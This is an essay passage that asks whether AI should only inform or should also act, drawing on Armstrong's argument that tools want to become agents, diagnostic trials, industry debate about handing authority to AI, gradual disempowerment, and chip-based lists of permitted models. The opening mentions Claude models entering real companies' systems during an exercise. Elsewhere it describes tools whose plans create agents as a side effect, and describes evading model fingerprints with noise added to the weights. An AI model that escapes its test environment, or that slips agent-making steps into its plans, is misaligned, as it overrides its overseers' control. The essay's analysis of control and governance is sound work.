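The worst an agent can do directly is at least as bad as the worst a tool can do. An agent with the heart patient's payment card could just send her a list of hospitals, but it could also spend her savings. The score is also a problem because it measures what the developers rewarded, which may differ from what she wants. The Claude models that entered real companies' systems in 2026 could have stopped to ask whether they were still in an exercise, and the proof requires only that they had that option.

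### When the best plan is to let the AI act

Suppose the heart patient asks a tool for the quickest way to arrange her operation. An honest answer might be to give the tool her calendar, medical file and payment card so it can make the arrangements itself. Stuart Armstrong made this point in *Tools want to become agents*. A good plan makes the best use of the user's resources, and the AI is one of them, perhaps the most valuable. For almost any goal, the tool's top-ranked plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This plan gets better as the tool gets smarter, and the tool doesn't need a desire to act to recommend it, only the ability to rank plans correctly.

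People can reject a plan that openly proposes creating an agent. Armstrong pointed out that the plan could instead be a complicated scheme that creates one as a side effect.

A commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent that never stops. Someone replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop restricts the tool but not the contents of the plan. Other commenters complained that nobody had described the tool precisely enough to say how it would fail. Armstrong agreed that he had only a toy case and that the hard question was how far it applied to real systems.

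A designer can block the simple version by telling the tool to rank only plans in which people do all the acting, just as a designer could limit it to plans within a budget. The user then gets a slower plan and may know that a faster one exists. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. This gradual change fits what has happened better than Armstrong's single leap does. ChatGPT began by answering questions and now includes agents that shop.

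### Whether people still add anything

Chess players have tested for decades whether a person can improve on a machine's play. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which each player may use a computer. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. A few years later, players below grandmaster level were winning by choosing among moves that programs proposed. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human's job is now mostly to prepare opening moves in advance.

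Chess has fixed rules, no hidden information and an undisputed winner, so it is close to a best case for machines. Results on other tasks are more mixed. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Measured against that better performer, teams gained when it was the person and lost when it was the AI. They also tended to lose on decision tasks and did relatively well on creative ones. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) overstates the evidence in saying that it consistently favours the combination over either one alone.

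Those experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Later medical trials suggest that how people and AI are combined matters, though the combination hasn't yet beaten AI alone. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90. The next year, Selin Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a system that made its own diagnosis and then showed where it and the clinician disagreed. Clinicians scored 82 to 85 per cent with this system and 75 without it, while the AI alone scored 90.

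The gap is wider on very hard cases. In October 2026 Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported that its diagnostic system was right in 83 per cent of simulated cases taken from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. The system questions a simulated patient, orders tests and has several AI agents debate the diagnosis. In an earlier, less fair version of the comparison, the doctors had no textbooks or search engines and were right only about 20 per cent of the time, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Reference materials narrowed the gap, but it is still large.

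Microsoft compared the AI with doctors who worked individually. The comparison didn't include doctors who used the AI, or the specialists and teams who usually handle such cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation can't show what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

A doctor would find it hard to improve on such a system by overruling it, as a rough calculation shows. In 100 of the hard cases, the AI gets 83 right and 17 wrong. Suppose the doctor always finds the right diagnosis when she overrules a wrong one. If she overrules one in ten of the AI's correct answers, she introduces about eight errors, so she has to correct about eight of the AI's 17 errors to match its accuracy. In general, to match the AI she must be almost five times as likely to overrule a wrong diagnosis as a right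 one. A doctor who gets 36 per cent of these cases right may well fail to do this.

However, a diagnosis is only advice. A doctor who adopted all of the system's answers would get the same 83 per cent while still examining, prescribing and operating herself. Microsoft's result is a reason to follow the AI more closely, but it doesn't show who should act. People who want a human check also worry mainly about a rare, disastrous action rather than average accuracy. A check that stopped one could be worth having even if it made ordinary decisions slightly worse. None of these experiments included such an action.

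Gwern makes a similar point about aviation, where most accidents now involve human error and it is unclear whether a pilot makes a flight safer. But accident figures don't count the flights that pilots saved, so they can't settle the question either.

### AI does the work and people govern

Many people in the industry favour a compromise in which AI carries out whole tasks and people keep control of government and other basic choices. A public quarrel in November 2026 showed how widely the industry accepts it.

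Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once the cars are proven safer. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In February, he said that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024, he imagined AI systems leading research laboratories and giving people orders. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

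Anthropic's rivals had been attacking this view without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, calls the expectation of a handover the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he told a Harvard audience that people in the industry share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

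Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he considered wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. For tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, he thought more autonomy would save many lives, but that companies might need to slow some uses to protect jobs and limit how far AI builds the next AI without supervision. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

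He also accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while selling much the same products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The charge is fair, since OpenAI and Meta both sell personal agents. Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", which is close to what Amodei says. The executives disagree about tone and about each other, but none of them proposed that AI should only inform.

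The compromise answers much of Gwern's case. A parliament can take a week over a law without losing the benefit of agents that write software in minutes. But many tasks involve governing. Booking one patient's operation is just a task, but running a hospital's whole operating list means deciding who waits, and therefore sometimes who dies. An agent could run that list from start to finish under general rules that people had approved, and make thousands of choices that the rules didn't foresee.

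Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues raise a deeper objection in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and economies have served people largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does the work, a state can live on taxes from AI profits and has less reason to care what its citizens want. People could keep every formal right to govern while their votes mattered less and less. This is a prediction about a society that doesn't yet exist, and some states that live on oil revenue still treat their citizens well. But handing tasks to AI may still weaken the government that is supposed to supervise the AI.

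### A predictor with a loop around it

A government that limited AI to informing would have to stop people from turning these tools into agents. A short program is enough to turn a predictor into an agent, and evaluating 20 possible actions at each of 50 steps would take 1,000 queries. The predictor is the difficult and expensive part to build, and the rule allows it. A very good predictor could even make the problem worse, because anyone who later used it to build an agent would start with an excellent planner.

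Bengio and colleagues would let audited code act, with the predictor checking each action for harm. This is the best technical reply to the argument from speed. In the ten-hour task, an automatic check would replace the hour of human approval. Even if the check doubled the AI's time from six minutes to twelve, the task would still go 50 times faster than before, compared with 9 times faster with human approval.

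Letting an AI act under a guardrail written in code keeps most of the speed but gives up human-only action, and it depends on people leaving the guardrail in place. An auditor can read the code but not the thousand estimates it relies on. A company racing its competitors could also remove the guardrail and double its speed again.

### The demand for agents

*Aren't AIs just tools?* observes that companies build agents because customers ask for them and investors are keen. The developers are among the heaviest users. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026, and that this speeds up work on the next model. Anthropic sells the product, and the figure doesn't show how much of the code people reviewed. But a firm that forbade AI to write and run code would find it hard to keep up. Criminals have adopted agents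 too. The Harvard Crimson mentions a hacker who used them in October to break into more than a hundred company websites.

Demand hasn't grown everywhere. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an Uber executive said the company's AI costs were getting harder to justify, and that Microsoft was cancelling some of its licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Advertised jobs for software engineers had risen by 18 per cent in a year, while all advertised jobs had fallen by about 4 per cent. Agents can therefore be too expensive, and people still have work to do alongside them. But prices usually fall, and neither fact suggests that companies would willingly go back to tools.

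Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive out organisations that keep people involved, leaving those that don't. Armies face the same pressure. Amodei has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. By September, AI developers were saying that they couldn't safely slow the race alone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

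AI developers have nevertheless accepted some limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This delays agents but doesn't restrict what they may do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, measured by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they specify no initial limit, inspector or penalty. Perplexity also doesn't distinguish informing from acting, so LawZero's predictor could exceed the limit if it predicted text extremely well, while a mediocre agent with access to a bank account could pass.

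### Laws that require a human decision

Some laws already reserve certain decisions for people. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects on them are serious, with exceptions such as when they have explicitly consented. Under a California law in force since 2025, health insurers can use AI to sort claims, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse a patient's treatment as medically unnecessary.

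Such duties show that lawmakers can require a human decision in one field without banning agents everywhere, but they are easy to satisfy in name only. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed rejections of more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a program. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the report, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the account.

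In a related case before the EU's highest court, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. In effect, the judges accepted the critics' main claim about tools and oracles, that an adviser can decide by advising. To apply this test, a court can ask how often the human departs from the advice and how long each decision takes. If a hospital's doctors approve 99.9 per cent of an AI's plans within seconds, a judge has good reason to treat the AI as the one deciding.

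Rivals can agree to leave a decision to humans when a mistake would be catastrophic for both. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement has no inspections, and it covers an action no government wants to perform often. Speed also matters less in that decision than avoiding an accidental war. By contrast, people use AI booking agents constantly, most of the agents' errors are small, and every user saves time.

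### Lists of permitted models

Laws like these bind companies that regulators can find. For everyone else, ank would rely on the lists of permitted models in graphics chips. Each chip would contact a central server every few days, much as a games console checks a purchase. Owners would trade in their old chips before a deadline, after which those chips would stop working. ank thinks manufacturers would welcome this, because they would sell the replacements and could take a commission of 15 to 30 per cent on paid models.

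A chip could recognise a model by a fingerprint calculated from its weights. Buck's trick of adding a little noise to the weights would defeat ank's original list of forbidden models, because the noise changes the fingerprint but hardly changes the model. Someone could even change the weights without changing the model's behaviour at all, so no list could contain every variant.

A list of permitted models would block this trick, since an altered model isn't on it. A larger weakness is that the loop that turns a predictor into an agent is ordinary code that can run on an ordinary processor. The chip could detect that an approved model was answering a thousand approved questions, but not whether a person or a program was asking them. It could limit the number of questions per hour, but this would also hamper scientists who use the predictor heavily, and LawZero's own method of averaging over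 many explanations.

ank is right that a few chip makers are easier to supervise than millions of programmers, and such controls could keep the most dangerous models off most machines. Whoever kept the list would also decide which advisers people could use at all, and ank suggests that this could be an international agency. States could still make chips of their own. Hardware lists can restrict which models run, but they can't ensure that the models only inform.

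### How Karnofsky's forecast has fared

In 2012 Karnofsky thought a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". For about ten years this view seemed more plausible than his critics had expected. Language models became very general by predicting text, without acting on the world, and the best-known products only answered questions. This surprised many people who had thought such broad ability would require agency.

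Language models turned out to be less like Google Maps than Karnofsky had imagined. Gwern had regarded the danger of goal-seeking inside a tool as mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, turned out to imitate agents well. Karnofsky's two steps are still separate in the sense that engineers can choose whether a program displays a model's plan or executes it. He expected them to display it, but from about 2025 companies increasingly chose to execute it, and by December 2026 some of the most widely used products had agents turned on by default.

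Karnofsky's forecast was partly right about what people could build but wrong about what they would build. Gwern predicted the commercial outcome much better, though very capable tools came first and agents grew out of them. Companies reached the abilities of the early 2020s without needing agents, so a rule limiting AI to tools wouldn't throw away everything AI can do. But the rule would have to bind all competitors at once, because a company that follows it alone now loses customers.
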